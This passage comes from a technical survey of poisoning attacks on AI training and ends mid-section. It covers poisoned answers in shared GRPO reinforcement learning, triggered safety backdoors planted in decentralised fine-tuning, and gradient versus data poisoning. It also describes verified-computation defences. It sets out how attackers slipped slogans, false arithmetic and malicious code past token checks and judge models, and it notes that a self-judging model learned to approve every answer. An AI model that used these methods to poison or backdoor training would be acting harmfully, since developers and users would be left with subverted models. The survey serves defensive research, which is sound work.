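Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, developers can do without human preferences. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, call group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) the dominant algorithm for training models to reason. The model answers each question several times. An answer typically gets a reward of 1 if the final result is right and in the required format, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares each reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

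advantage = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If three of 12 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. The algorithm applies an answer's advantage to every token in it, making them all more likely or all less likely.

Bad content can earn credit when an answer's final result is correct. For example, an irrelevant slogan in a correct solution receives the same credit, 1.73, as the useful reasoning.

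*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* calls GRPO essentially robust to preference poisoning when one trusted organisation runs it, because there are no preference labels to corrupt. The lack of labels doesn't protect it if outsiders write some of the answers. GRPO suits shared training because participants can exchange short texts instead of gradients, which take up 128 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion parameters. Each participant downloads everyone's answers, scores them and updates its own copy of the model.

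In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) attacked this arrangement using only the shared answers. Three honest participants and one malicious one trained Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters, giving 12 answers to each question. The malicious participant submitted correct solutions with harmful or useless content added. The table shows what the honest models learned within 100 training steps and how two defences performed.

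| What the attacker added | Effect on honest models | Checking each token | Using a judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase "All hail to the thief" | In almost 100% of answers | Stopped | Stopped |
| The claim that 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% success | Not stopped | Spread until step 50, then faded |
| Code that loads the attacker's library | Just over 50% success | Stopped | Stopped |
| Needlessly long reasoning | Answers more than doubled in length | Not stopped | Not stopped |

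The phrase took only about 40 steps to reach that level. Models with 3 billion parameters learned most of the attacks more slowly.

A minority of poisoned answers is enough, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a share q of the group is poisoned and correct, and every other answer is wrong. The mean reward is q, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), and each poisoned answer has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q). The total push from the poison is q times that advantage, or √(q(1 − q)). It peaks at 0.5 when half the answers are poisoned, but it is still 0.4 when only a fifth are.

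Poisoned answers influence training less when more of the honest answers are correct. If three of 12 answers are poisoned and correct, each has an advantage of 1.73 when none of the nine honest answers is correct, but only 0.58 when six are. Attacks therefore work best early in training or on hard questions.

An attacker's success also depends on how participants divide the work. If all participants answer the same questions, an attacker who contributes very few answers fails. If each participant picks its own questions and supplies all the answers to them, an attacker can submit half poisoned solutions and half gibberish, so that the poisoned ones look excellent by comparison. In this arrangement, the false-arithmetic attack remained almost as successful when the attacker contributed a smaller share.

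Hiding the correct results from participants didn't help. The attacker could generate several solutions and assume that the most common result was right.

### Checking the shared answers

The token check works only if everyone has the same model. Each participant runs the shared model over an incoming answer and rejects it if any token is not among the model's 50 most likely at that point. The slogan fails this test, but "5" is likely enough after "2 + 2 =" to pass. The long answers also pass, because the attacker got them by sampling 80 answers from the model and keeping the longest correct one.

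Blagoev and colleagues point out that participants could instead replay the whole generation from a public random seed and accept only an exact match. The attacker must not be able to choose the seed, just as they must not be able to choose the order of batches in a central run. According to *DiFR* (2025), exact replay is rarely possible in practice, but a shared seed can make the output predictable enough for a checker to spot most deviations.

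The judge in the experiments was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. When asked to explain its reasoning before deciding, it accepted only 1.5% of the false arithmetic and 3.8% of the slogans, but it also rejected about a quarter of the high-quality honest solutions. A judge with 32 billion parameters accepted almost all the honest solutions but also 37% of the slogans, perhaps because its judgments depended mainly on the mathematics.

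Blagoev and colleagues also tried letting the model in training judge incoming answers itself. The model ended up approving every answer, because it received no reward for catching poisoned ones. None of the attacks tested was designed to fool a judge, so an attacker who knew about the defence might do better.

### Training runs that anyone can join

When *Hail to the Thief* appeared in 2025, the researchers knew of no active shared reinforcement-learning system that paid its participants, but open participation had already begun. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a reasoning model trained this way across many locations, thanks its computing contributors, including many identified only by online handles.

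Open runs can also pretrain a model from scratch. *Agora* (2026) describes a run, open to anyone, that trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters for 40 days. It used 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and a few machines belonging to the organisers. The training loss stayed close to that of a conventional central run, even though machines kept failing.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger open run in which participants send updates instead of answers. A validator tests some updates on small data samples, keeps a running ranking of participants and chooses whose work to include in each round. It also rescales the updates by their median length so that no participant can dominate the average with a very large one. These measures address crude sabotage and free-riding, but a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact could be harder to catch.

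Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, built a backdoor attack for training runs in which each participant holds a few layers of the model. The attacker held the second of four parts of a 1-billion-parameter model and saw the numbers passing between layers but not the text. Before the run, the attacker trained a backdoored version of that part. Then, during fine-tuning on financial conversations, they added the difference between the backdoored and original versions to the real part in small steps.

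The attack hardly changed the run's loss. The fine-tuned model answered 80% of dangerous requests safely without the attack, but only 6% after it when the request contained the trigger. Further safety training erased a version of the backdoor that was added all at once, but this one still worked on about 60% of dangerous requests with the trigger. The attacker needs a copy of the starting model, so this exact method suits fine-tuning better than a pretraining run that starts from random parameters.

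Having other participants repeat every calculation exposes this kind of tampering. *SENTINEL* (2026) reports that this caught all the attacks tested but halved the speed of training.

### Where the two-way split breaks down

The attack in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* is harder to classify than any of these. The attacker poisons a model before reinforcement learning begins, and during training the model sends queries to a server that the attacker runs. The attacker can't see or alter the training data, the reward function or the code, but can send any reply. If the reward signal reinforces behaviour based on those replies, the model keeps the resulting bias even when it no longer contacts the server.

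The table applies the four questions from the start of the report to each attacker.

| Attacker | Must control | Must commit | Can send | Evidence left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | A share of the comparisons | Before the reward model trains | Prompts and choices | The labelled comparisons |
| Voting user | One or more accounts | Before each retraining | Prompts and votes | Logs of prompts, answers and votes |
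| GRPO participant | A share of the answers | At each step | Any text, but only text the grader accepts earns credit | The submitted answers, if anyone keeps them |
| Holder of some layers | One part of the model | At each step | Any numbers | The exchanged numbers, if anyone keeps them |
| Server operator | An earlier version of the model and a server it contacts | At each query | Any reply | Records of the queries and replies |

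The annotator and the voter poison data, while the participant who holds model layers poisons the learning process. The malicious GRPO participant fits both descriptions. Honest participants use the shared answers as training examples, and their algorithm processes them as designed. But the algorithm is also supposed to generate those answers from the current model, and the attacker substitutes their own text. Blagoev and colleagues call their attacks model poisoning, even though the participants exchange no parameters or gradients. A fake survey user who forges the randomiser's output creates a similar ambiguity.

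The server operator changes neither a stored dataset nor the training code. The server's replies become training data only because the model requested them during training.

An attack on the learning process can also corrupt data collected later. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes this in federated reinforcement learning, where clients gather experience by acting in simulated environments. Once the server accepts a malicious update, the shared policy behaves differently, so honest clients encounter different situations and collect different data. An inspection might find that every honest client recorded its experience accurately, even though the attacker had influenced that experience.

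In all these cases, it is clear when the attacker must commit, and that timing determines when the developer should check. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers an attacker who can only flip labels in a fixed set of comparisons, so a developer can take as long as necessary to inspect the set before training. A voter can see after each release whether the last attempt worked and try again, so the developer has to inspect every new batch. With shared GRPO, the checks have to keep up with every training step.

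However, timing is a poor guide to how much damage an attack will do. An attacker who poisons DPO comparisons commits early but can still succeed by poisoning 2% of them, and the slogan in *Hail to the Thief* stayed the same throughout training. Timing also doesn't distinguish the GRPO participant from the holder of the layers, since both can act at every step. The participant must send text that other people can read and a grader will reward, whereas the holder of the layers can send numbers whose purpose nobody can tell by looking at them.

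## Whether poisoned data can do as much harm as poisoned updates

A federated client that can send any update can imitate a data poisoner by training on bad examples and sending the result. It is much less clear whether a data poisoner can imitate a client that forges updates. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, poisoned data usually did far less damage than crafted updates, but more carefully designed poisoned data might have done as much.

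An attacker who forges updates has two advantages over one who poisons data. The forger can submit any list of numbers as an update, while a poisoned example can produce only the gradients that the loss function allows. The forger can also look at the current model and choose a new update every round, while a data poisoner usually has to choose the poisoned examples before training starts. Researchers disagree about how much these advantages matter, largely because they make different assumptions about what the data poisoner can do and measure different kinds of harm.

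### From a forged gradient to a dataset

In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that the two attacks are equivalent under certain conditions. They studied personalised federated learning, in which each user n trains a personal model θₙ on their own data Dₙ and all users share a global model ρ. Training minimises

Σₙ L(θₙ, Dₙ) + Σₙ R(ρ, θₙ).

The first sum measures how badly the personal models fit their users' data, and the second penalises them for straying from the global model.

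The theorem concerns an attacker who wants the global model to reach a particular target. It states that forged gradients can take the global model to the target if and only if, for any margin of error, however small, the attacker has some dataset that brings the model within that margin. It requires four conditions:

- The loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck, and the learning rate is constant.
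- The penalty is the distance between the personal and global models, the square of that distance, or a smoothed version of it.
- The forged gradients converge, so that after enough rounds the attacker is sending almost the same vector each time.
- The system can recover any user's preferred model as accurately as desired if the user supplies enough examples labelled by that model, whatever data the other users supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this local PAC* learning, and they proved that linear and logistic regression satisfy it.

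The proof converts the forged gradients into a personal model, and then converts that model into a dataset. Once the forged gradient settles at some value g, the global model settles where g cancels the other users' gradients. An attacker can produce the same g by fixing a personal model and letting the penalty pull the global model toward it. If the penalty is λ times the squared distance between the two models and the target global model is θ†, the personal model should be θ† − g/(2λ). To obtain this model through normal training, the attacker uses it to label many inputs and then trains on them as the protocol requires. The fourth condition guarantees that training will recover a model very close to it.

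Suppose ten users each train a model that predicts y as w times x. Nine are honest and have so much data that their personal models stay at w = 2. The attacker wants the global model to be −8, and λ is 1. At −8, each honest user contributes a gradient of 2 × (−8 − 2) = −20, or −180 in total, so an attacker who can forge updates would send +180 to cancel them. The personal model that produces this gradient is −8 − 180/2 = −98, and the average of nine 2s and one −98 is −8. A data poisoner can get the same result by submitting many examples with x = 1 and y = −98.

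This works only if the system accepts a label of −98. If every x had to be 1 and every label had to be between 0 and 20, no dataset would produce a personal model of −98.

For linear regression with the squared penalty, the attacker needs only one example, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of users, N, and its label in proportion to N², so a simple outlier check might reject it. The attacker could instead submit about N² examples of ordinary size, or on the order of 100 million for 10,000 users.

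Attacking a classifier of handwritten digits took much less data. Farhadkhani and colleagues chose a target model that is always wrong, labelling every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. They designed a gradient attack that works out the other users' combined gradient from the last change in the global model, then converted this attack into poisoned data by generating images close to the boundary between labels, where examples are most informative about the model that labelled them. An attacker with 2,000 such images succeeded against ten honest users with 6,000 images each. When the penalty was the plain distance, which limits the length of every user's gradient, even the original gradient attack failed.

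The theorem also shows that known limits on defences against forged gradients apply to poisoned data. No algorithm can give a useful guarantee when half or more of the users are malicious. If F of the N users are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the global model's distance from the honest users' average stays below F/(N − F) times the largest disagreement between two honest users. With 20 malicious users out of 100, this bound is a quarter of the largest disagreement, however much data the honest users provide.

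### Limits of the equivalence

The theorem compares only where the global model ends up. It doesn't cover a forger who wants to disrupt training along the way, or one who never settles on one gradient. It also assumes that the server simply adds up the gradients. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that the analysis therefore doesn't apply to training with robust aggregation.

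The theorem also does not cover most neural networks. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not its answers, so there is no single preferred model for the system to recover. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest applying the theorem to the last layer alone, with the earlier layers frozen. To convert that attack into data, the attacker would have to create inputs that the frozen layers turn into the numbers the attack requires.

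The theorem also doesn't limit how much data the attacker can supply. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) calculated how much an attacker needs when the poison is fixed in advance and everyone's data go into one dataset, in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. Training can settle on a target model only if the gradients of the clean and poisoned examples cancel there. In least-squares regression, a single example can have a gradient of any size, so any share of poison can be enough. In logistic regression, an example's gradient can only be so large in the required direction. If s is the dot product of the target model's parameters with the clean data's average gradient, the ratio of poisoned to clean data must be at least about s/0.28. When s is 0.028, the attacker has to add at least about one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

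The result for logistic regression is consistent with the equivalence theorem, which assumes the attacker can add examples until they outweigh everyone else's. The result also explains why an attacker with a small share of the data may be unable to reach a target that someone forging updates could reach easily.

Lu and colleagues compared an earlier data poisoning attack on neural networks with direct changes to the networks' parameters. Adding 3% poisoned data changed a digit classifier's parameters by 74% of their original size, but mostly in directions that did little harm, so accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.0%. A smaller direct change of 50% reduced accuracy to about 73%.

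### Images that imitate malicious gradients

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, considered such comparisons unfair because gradient attackers usually recalculate their attack in every round, while data poisoners get only one attempt. They let both adapt in every round, leaving expressive power as the only difference. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so a data poisoner chooses 3,072 numbers per image, each from 0 to 255. A gradient attacker chooses a number of any size for every parameter in the model, and there are usually far more than 3,072 parameters.

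The researchers adapted gradient inversion, a technique for breaching privacy in federated learning. A spy who sees a client's gradient reconstructs the client's private images by searching for images that would produce that gradient. A solution exists because real images produced the gradient, whereas a poisoner starts from a malicious gradient that may not match any image. In each round, the poisoner computed a malicious gradient, searched for valid images whose gradients came as close to it as possible, and added them to the training batch.

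The attacker knew the model's current parameters and the training algorithm but couldn't see the clean images in the batch, so it estimated their gradients from a separate set of similar images. The researchers tried to imitate three gradient attacks. Gradient ascent reverses the average gradient, and the orthogonal attack turns it at a right angle so that training stalls. Little is Enough shifts each entry of the gradient by a multiple of the honest gradients' standard deviation, so the altered gradient is hard to distinguish from an honest one.

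When the attacker sent gradients directly and the server used a plain average, all three attacks held a convolutional network to 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, with 1% of the batch malicious. When the attacker instead poisoned 1% of the images, only Little is Enough did comparable damage, making training collapse in three of four runs even though every poisoned image was valid. Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first data poisoning attack to make a neural network completely useless. The other two attacks slowed training slightly at most.

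Several changes to the training made the images less effective:

- Adam, a popular training algorithm that rescales the gradient before each step, prevented the collapse. With 20% of the batch poisoned to imitate gradient ascent, the model's best accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 61.2%, though it took 34 epochs to get there instead of 4. Attackers who sent gradients directly still reduced the model to guessing under Adam.
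- Multi-Krum, set to tolerate 10% malicious inputs, rejected nearly all the images that imitated gradient ascent when they made up 5% of the batch. It accepted 91% of those that imitated Little is Enough, and accuracy fell sharply.
- Vision transformers, a newer type of image model, were harder to damage and required more poison.
- Keeping the best model from the run, instead of the last, limited the harm.

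The attack was also weaker when the poisoned images had to look almost identical to real photographs, and stronger when pixel values could go outside the normal range. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that gradient attacks are stronger overall, but that data poisoning can sometimes do as much harm.

Someone who edits web pages before a crawl couldn't carry out this attack, because it requires seeing the model's parameters and supplying new images in every batch. A federated client can do both, but it can usually send the malicious gradient directly, which works better. The attack therefore matters most where outsiders can see the model and keep supplying examples but can't change the computation.

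### Changing only the labels

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) puts even tighter limits on what the data poisoner can change. The attacker can't alter images and can relabel only a limited share of those under its control, but it sees the model and the honest gradients in every round. For each image, it works out which label would produce the gradient that most opposes honest training. It then relabels the images for which the change would have the largest effect. The paper proves that, for softmax regression (logistic regression with more than two classes) and a plain average of the gradients, this is the attacker's best choice in a single round, though it may not be the best over a whole training run.

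Having more images to choose from often helped the attacker more than being able to relabel a larger share of them. An attacker who controls 40% of the data and relabels a quarter of it changes 10% of all labels, as does one who controls 10% and relabels all of it. But the first attacker can pick the most harmful changes from four times as many images.

The researchers designed the attack for a plain average, but it also damaged small neural networks trained with the median and the trimmed mean. In those tests, it did almost as much damage as the Little is Enough attack sent as gradients, while random relabelling did much less. This suggests that Fang and colleagues' label flipping was weak partly because their clients flipped every label regardless of the current model.

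However, the comparison favours label flipping. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi fixed the shift in Little is Enough at three standard deviations, whereas stronger gradient attacks adjust its size to suit the aggregation rule. They also matched the share of relabelled examples to the share of malicious clients, so the label flipper could control more examples than the gradient attacker. The trimmed mean removed only 10% of the values at each end, although the attacks involved up to 45% of the data or clients.

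### Why both attacks can mislead training equally

Robust aggregation might be excessive if attackers can only poison data. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) asked whether defenders could get a better guarantee if attackers could not forge updates. They measured optimisation error, which here is how far the trained model's loss on the honest clients' data exceeds the lowest possible loss.

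Suppose f of n clients are malicious. Let ζ² measure how much the honest clients' gradients differ from one another, and let μ measure how quickly the loss rises away from its minimum. The paper proves that data poisoning alone can force an error of order

(f/n) × (ζ²/μ)

on any algorithm of the usual kind, in which clients compute gradients and a server combines what they send. It also proves that a version of the trimmed mean keeps the error to the same order against Byzantine clients. In this version, each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, to reduce random noise. The proofs assume smooth losses that satisfy a condition somewhat weaker than strong convexity.

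The lower bound relies on the fact that the server can't tell attackers from honest clients with unusual data, an ambiguity that limits every aggregation rule. Attackers can create this ambiguity without forging anything, by filling their datasets with unusual examples and following the protocol exactly.

Two bounds "of the same order" can still differ by a large constant factor. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the construction behind the lower bound gives an error of about 0.06 × ζ²/μ, while the guarantee against Byzantine clients limits the error to 12 × ζ²/μ, almost 200 times larger. The theorem shows that both worst cases grow in the same way as attackers become more numerous or honest clients more varied, but not that the two attacks do equal harm in any particular system.

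The same paper compares poison concentrated in a few clients with poison spread across all of them. If b of every client's m examples are corrupted, the error is of order (b/m) × (σ²/μ), where σ² measures the variation among the examples within a client. An attacker with a fixed number of poisoned examples therefore does more harm by concentrating them in a few clients when the variation between clients is greater than the variation within them. This may well be true of phone users, whose habits vary widely.

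### When one training example changes the result

A model can fit its training data well and still fail on new examples. Its generalisation error is the difference between its average loss on new data and on training data. Farhadkhani and colleagues did not study this error separately, but Boudou and colleagues did, and found that Byzantine clients can do more harm to generalisation than data poisoners can.

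The analysis uses a measure called uniform stability. It compares two models trained under the same kind of attack, on sets of honest data that differ in a single example. The training algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if the expected difference between the models' losses never exceeds ε on any example. A small ε means that no single training example has much influence on the model, and the generalisation error can't exceed ε on average.

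An attack increases ε. Boudou and colleagues calculated by how much for convex losses and an aggregation rule called SMEA, which averages the n − f gradients with the smallest spread. Leaving out factors that are the same for both attacks, the added instability is

- of order f/(n − f) under data poisoning, and
- at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)) under Byzantine failures, if f is at least n/3.

The table applies these formulas to 15 clients.

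| Malicious clients | Data poisoning | Byzantine failures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 3.0 |

The ratio keeps growing in larger systems where almost half the clients are malicious. With 500 malicious clients out of 1,001, it is about 22. These figures also leave out constants, so they show how the gap grows but not exactly how much worse a Byzantine attack would be.

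A simplified version of the paper's example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose 15 clients train a model with one parameter, each honest client has one example, and every possible example produces a gradient between −1 and 1. Five honest clients send 1, five send −1, and the five Byzantine clients send 2. SMEA averages the ten values with the smallest variance. The ten honest values have a variance of 1, but the five 2s and five 1s have a variance of only 0.25, so SMEA returns their average of 1.5, a larger gradient than any example could produce.

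The attackers also watch what the honest clients send. If a change to one honest client's example makes that client send 0 instead of 1, the attackers switch to sending an enormous number. SMEA then discards the attackers' values and returns the honest average, −0.1. Changing a single example therefore shifts the aggregated gradient by 1.6, and the effect accumulates at every step.

If the attackers had to choose a poisoned dataset before training, they could achieve at most 1.2. Changing one honest example can make SMEA replace at most five of its ten chosen clients. Each replacement changes a gradient by at most 2, so together they move the average by at most 5 × 2/10 = 1. The changed example itself adds at most 0.2.

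Either of the forger's advantages is enough to exceed that limit here. Attackers who can adapt but must use real examples could supply gradients of 1 in one case and −1 in the other, a difference of 2. Attackers who can send any number but must send the same one in both cases could choose a value just under 3. SMEA accepts that value with the original honest examples but rejects it after the change, because the honest values are then less spread out. The difference is about 2.1. Attackers who can both adapt and send any number could reach about 3.9.

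The better guarantee for data poisoning therefore holds only if the attacker commits to the poisoned data in advance. It doesn't cover an attacker who adapts the data during training, such as the one in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments or a user who votes on a chatbot's answers after every update.

### Fewer than a third of clients

The proof of the larger gap relies on having enough attackers to outweigh one half of the honest clients while SMEA discards the other half. When fewer than a third of the clients are malicious, any group SMEA selects that includes all the attackers must also include honest clients from both halves, so the attackers have to send less extreme values to avoid rejection.

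In this range, Boudou and colleagues proved only that the instability from Byzantine clients is at least of order f/(n − 2f) and at most of order √(f/(n − f)). With 20 malicious clients out of 100, these expressions equal 0.33 and 0.5, compared with 0.25 for data poisoning. They suspect that the lower bound gives the correct order for ordinary gradient descent with SMEA. If so, Byzantine clients are worse only by a constant factor. In a simulation with 15 clients, their Byzantine attack caused a larger generalisation error than the worst data poisoning for every number of attackers from one to seven, but one small example isn't enough to establish how the gap grows.

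Few real systems are likely to have attackers controlling a third of their clients, so the proven gap has little bearing on most deployments. It also comes from a worst case built to make generalisation error proportional to instability. Its main value is in showing that poorly designed attacks can't be the only reason data poisoning is weak in experiments.

### Reconciling the two results

The two theories are compatible because one concerns optimisation error and the other concerns stability. Optimisation error depends on how far the combined gradient is from the honest average, and well-chosen poisoned data can move it as far as forged updates can, up to constant factors. Stability depends on how quickly two almost identical training runs drift apart. A fixed poisoned dataset gives similar gradients in both runs as long as the two models remain similar, which limits the drift, whereas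 an attacker who forges updates can send completely different vectors in the two runs.

The theories also assume different ways of collecting data. In the main comparison by Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), honest clients draw fresh examples at every step, so the model has no fixed training set to overfit. Boudou and colleagues assume that each client collects its examples once and reuses them, as most real clients probably do.

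### When a plain average beats robust rules

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that robust aggregation can protect a model less well than plain averaging when attackers can only change labels and clients have very uneven data.

Suppose ten clients each have pictures of a different digit. Only one client pushes the model strongly towards recognising 7s, while the other nine push it slightly away. A trimmed mean is likely to discard the updates that would teach the model about 7s, because they are extreme. A plain average keeps both these and the poisoned updates, but the poisoned ones can do only limited damage if the attacker can't alter the images or forge the gradient.

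Peng and colleagues assume that a poisoned client's gradient is always within a distance A of the average honest gradient, and they prove this for softmax regression with poisoned labels. Let ξ be the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and that average, and let δ be the share of clients with poisoned labels. Plain averaging leaves an error of order δ²A², however much the honest clients differ. A robust rule's error depends on ξ instead. When the data are so uneven that A and ξ are about the same size, the paper gives the following bounds.

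| Rule | Order of error | Relative to the average, 10% poisoned | Relative to the average, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | δ²ξ² | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 2.0 | 100 |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 10 | 3.3 |

FABA repeatedly removes the update furthest from the average, and centred clipping shortens updates that lie too far from a reference point. No algorithm that treats all clients alike can do better than order δ²ξ² here, so the plain average is optimal up to a constant factor. The other rows are upper bounds, so the actual errors may be smaller.

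The researchers tested this with ten clients, one of which had poisoned labels. In some runs, the poisoned client replaced each label b with 9 − b. In others, it used whichever label had the lowest probability under the current model. When each client had only one class of images, the plain average gave the highest accuracy on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, although every rule did worse than the plain average did without an attack. The trimmed mean failed completely with neural networks.

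When every client had a similar mixture of images, the robust rules were usually at least as accurate as the plain average. For softmax regression on digits, the plain average was clearly the least accurate. Similar honest clients make ξ small, which reduces the robust rules' error, but the average still includes the full effect of the poisoned labels. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attack seriously damaged a plain average under these conditions, with data divided evenly among the clients.

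This result is compatible with the 2024 proof that a version of the trimmed mean is optimal against data poisoning, because the two assume different attackers. The proof allows poisoned data to produce gradients of any size, whereas Peng and colleagues limit the attacker to changing labels. Their result depends on that limit, because a single client that can forge its update can choose the global model when the server uses a plain average. An operator should therefore prefer the average only if clients' data are very uneven and something else prevents forgery. Boudou and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs, which can check that each update came from data the client had already committed to.

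## What verified computation stops and what it leaves

Zero-knowledge proofs would limit an attacker on the learning process to data poisoning. In Boudou and colleagues' definition, a data poisoner follows the prescribed algorithm on a dataset fixed before training. A client that must prove it did this can't send arbitrary vectors or change its data in response to other clients, but it can still choose bad data at the start.

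### Commitments and proofs

A commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. In a simple version, the client joins the data to a long random number and publishes a hash of the two. The random number stops anyone from testing guesses about the data against the hash. The client can't present different data later, because that would require finding a second input with the same hash. To commit to a whole dataset, the client hashes every example, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the client show that one example belongs to a dataset of a million by supplying about 20 other hashes.

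A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For training, the statement is a set of equations. Take the earlier one-parameter model, with w at 2, a learning rate of 0.01 and the example x = 3, y = 9. The client proves that it knows values that satisfy

p = wx, e = p − y, g = 2xe, w′ = w − 0.01g,

and that x and y match its commitment. The server knows w and the submitted w′, which is 2.18, and the proof reveals none of the other values.

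To submit −8, the client would have to commit to an example that produces a gradient of 1,000, such as x = 3 and y = −160.7. The proof alone doesn't prevent that, so the server must also require a proof that the hidden label lies in a sensible range, such as 0 to 20.

A neural network needs billions of such equations, and the verifier doesn't check them one by one. The client encodes its values as polynomials, commits to them, and then answers questions about them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at most at d points, so a false claim almost always fails. With a degree of a million and about 2²⁵⁴ possible points, it would pass less than once in 10⁷⁰ attempts.

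### From a dataset to an accepted update

In a federated system, the full procedure would have five steps:

1. Before training, the client commits to its dataset, and the server publishes the training program, including the learning rate and the data-processing rules.
2. In each round, the server sends the global model, and public random numbers determine which of the committed examples the client must use.
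3. The client computes its update and commits to it.
4. The client proves that the update follows from running the program on those examples, starting from that model.
5. The server checks the proof and that the update matches its commitment, and only then aggregates it.

An attack can become possible again if verification leaves out one step. If clients chose their own batches, an attacker could pick clean examples whose gradients resemble those of poisoned ones, as Shumailov and colleagues did in centralized training. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) describes a system for water infrastructure in which clients prove a statement about their data, but nothing proves that the update came from that data. A client can commit to genuine data, pass the check and then submit an update trained on other data.

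The proof also covers only the program the server published. If that program contains a malicious loss function, every client can prove it ran the malicious version correctly, so code review and signed builds are still necessary.

### Model sizes and proving times

Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image network, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Newer systems handle larger models, mostly by proving less. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) proves every part of a training step, but for a recurrent network with only 12 million parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached 13 billion parameters by proving low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs for LoRA but doesn't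 give the model size.

| System | Model | What it proves | Proving time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Fan | 12 million parameters | One full training step | 70 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues | 3 to 13 billion | One LoRA step on one example | 122–249 seconds, plus 156–554 for commitments | 1.9–3.7 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Not reported | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | 17–31 seconds | 0.18 seconds for a whole run |
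| Liang and colleagues | 1.1 to 13 billion | The finished model's score on a test | 41–131 seconds for the main operations | Under 0.5 seconds |

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) estimate in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving a LoRA step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. Proving is slower because proof systems replace the fast, low-precision arithmetic of AI chips with exact arithmetic on much larger numbers, and must account for every intermediate value. For the slowest model that Liao and colleagues tested, the proof and commitments for one step took 803 seconds in total. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 93 days on one data-centre graphics processor. A phone could not do this work at all, though a company could divide it among many processors.

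Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving a model's test score instead of its training. The trainer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses the test questions, and the trainer proves the model's score. The computation needed doesn't depend on how long training lasted. But a model with a backdoor would pass unless the auditor included the trigger, and the proof would still be valid if someone had tampered with the loss code. The method therefore doesn't limit an attacker to data poisoning.

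### Fake survey users who can't choose their reports

Under local differential privacy (LDP), each user only has to prove that they ran a short randomiser. *Preventing Output-Manipulation in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism* (Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2021) presents versions of kRR, OUE and OLH that enforce this.

For example, in a yes-or-no survey where devices report the true answer with probability 0.75, the user's device prepares an encrypted list of four answers, three true and one false, in random order. The collector picks a position without the device learning which, and can decrypt only the answer there. The device also proves that the list contains three copies of one answer and one of the other, without revealing which answer appears three times. A fake user can put three copies of a lie in the list but can't make the collector pick one of them.

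The fake user's gain therefore falls to what lying alone achieves. Verification removes more of the gain when privacy is stronger (smaller ε). With 5% fake users and one target item with a true frequency of 1%, it removes 95% of the gain from forged OUE reports when ε is 0.1, 69% when ε is 1 and 53% when ε is 3.

Verified computation also removes more of the attacker's gain when there are many targets, because a user who lies about their data can claim only one item. In Cao and colleagues' census test with ten targets, it would have removed about 97% of the gain from forged OUE reports. It would probably also have stopped their attack on lists of the most popular items, where lying alone had no effect.

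The main drawback is the amount of communication. In the kRR version, the encrypted list must contain every possible item at least once, so a survey with 1,024 items needs at least 1,024 entries per user. Longer lists match the intended probabilities more closely.

Kato and colleagues leave preventing users from lying about their item to future work. Bontekoe, Asghar and Turkmen (2024), in *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity*, prevent such lies when a trusted component produces the data. For example, a smart meter could sign each reading, and an app would then prove that it had randomised a signed reading correctly. This took under 2 seconds on the user's side and at most 7 milliseconds per user on the server. But no component can certify that somebody's stated opinion is honest, and an attacker could still buy real meters or interfere with what they measure.

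### Recomputing a sample of the work

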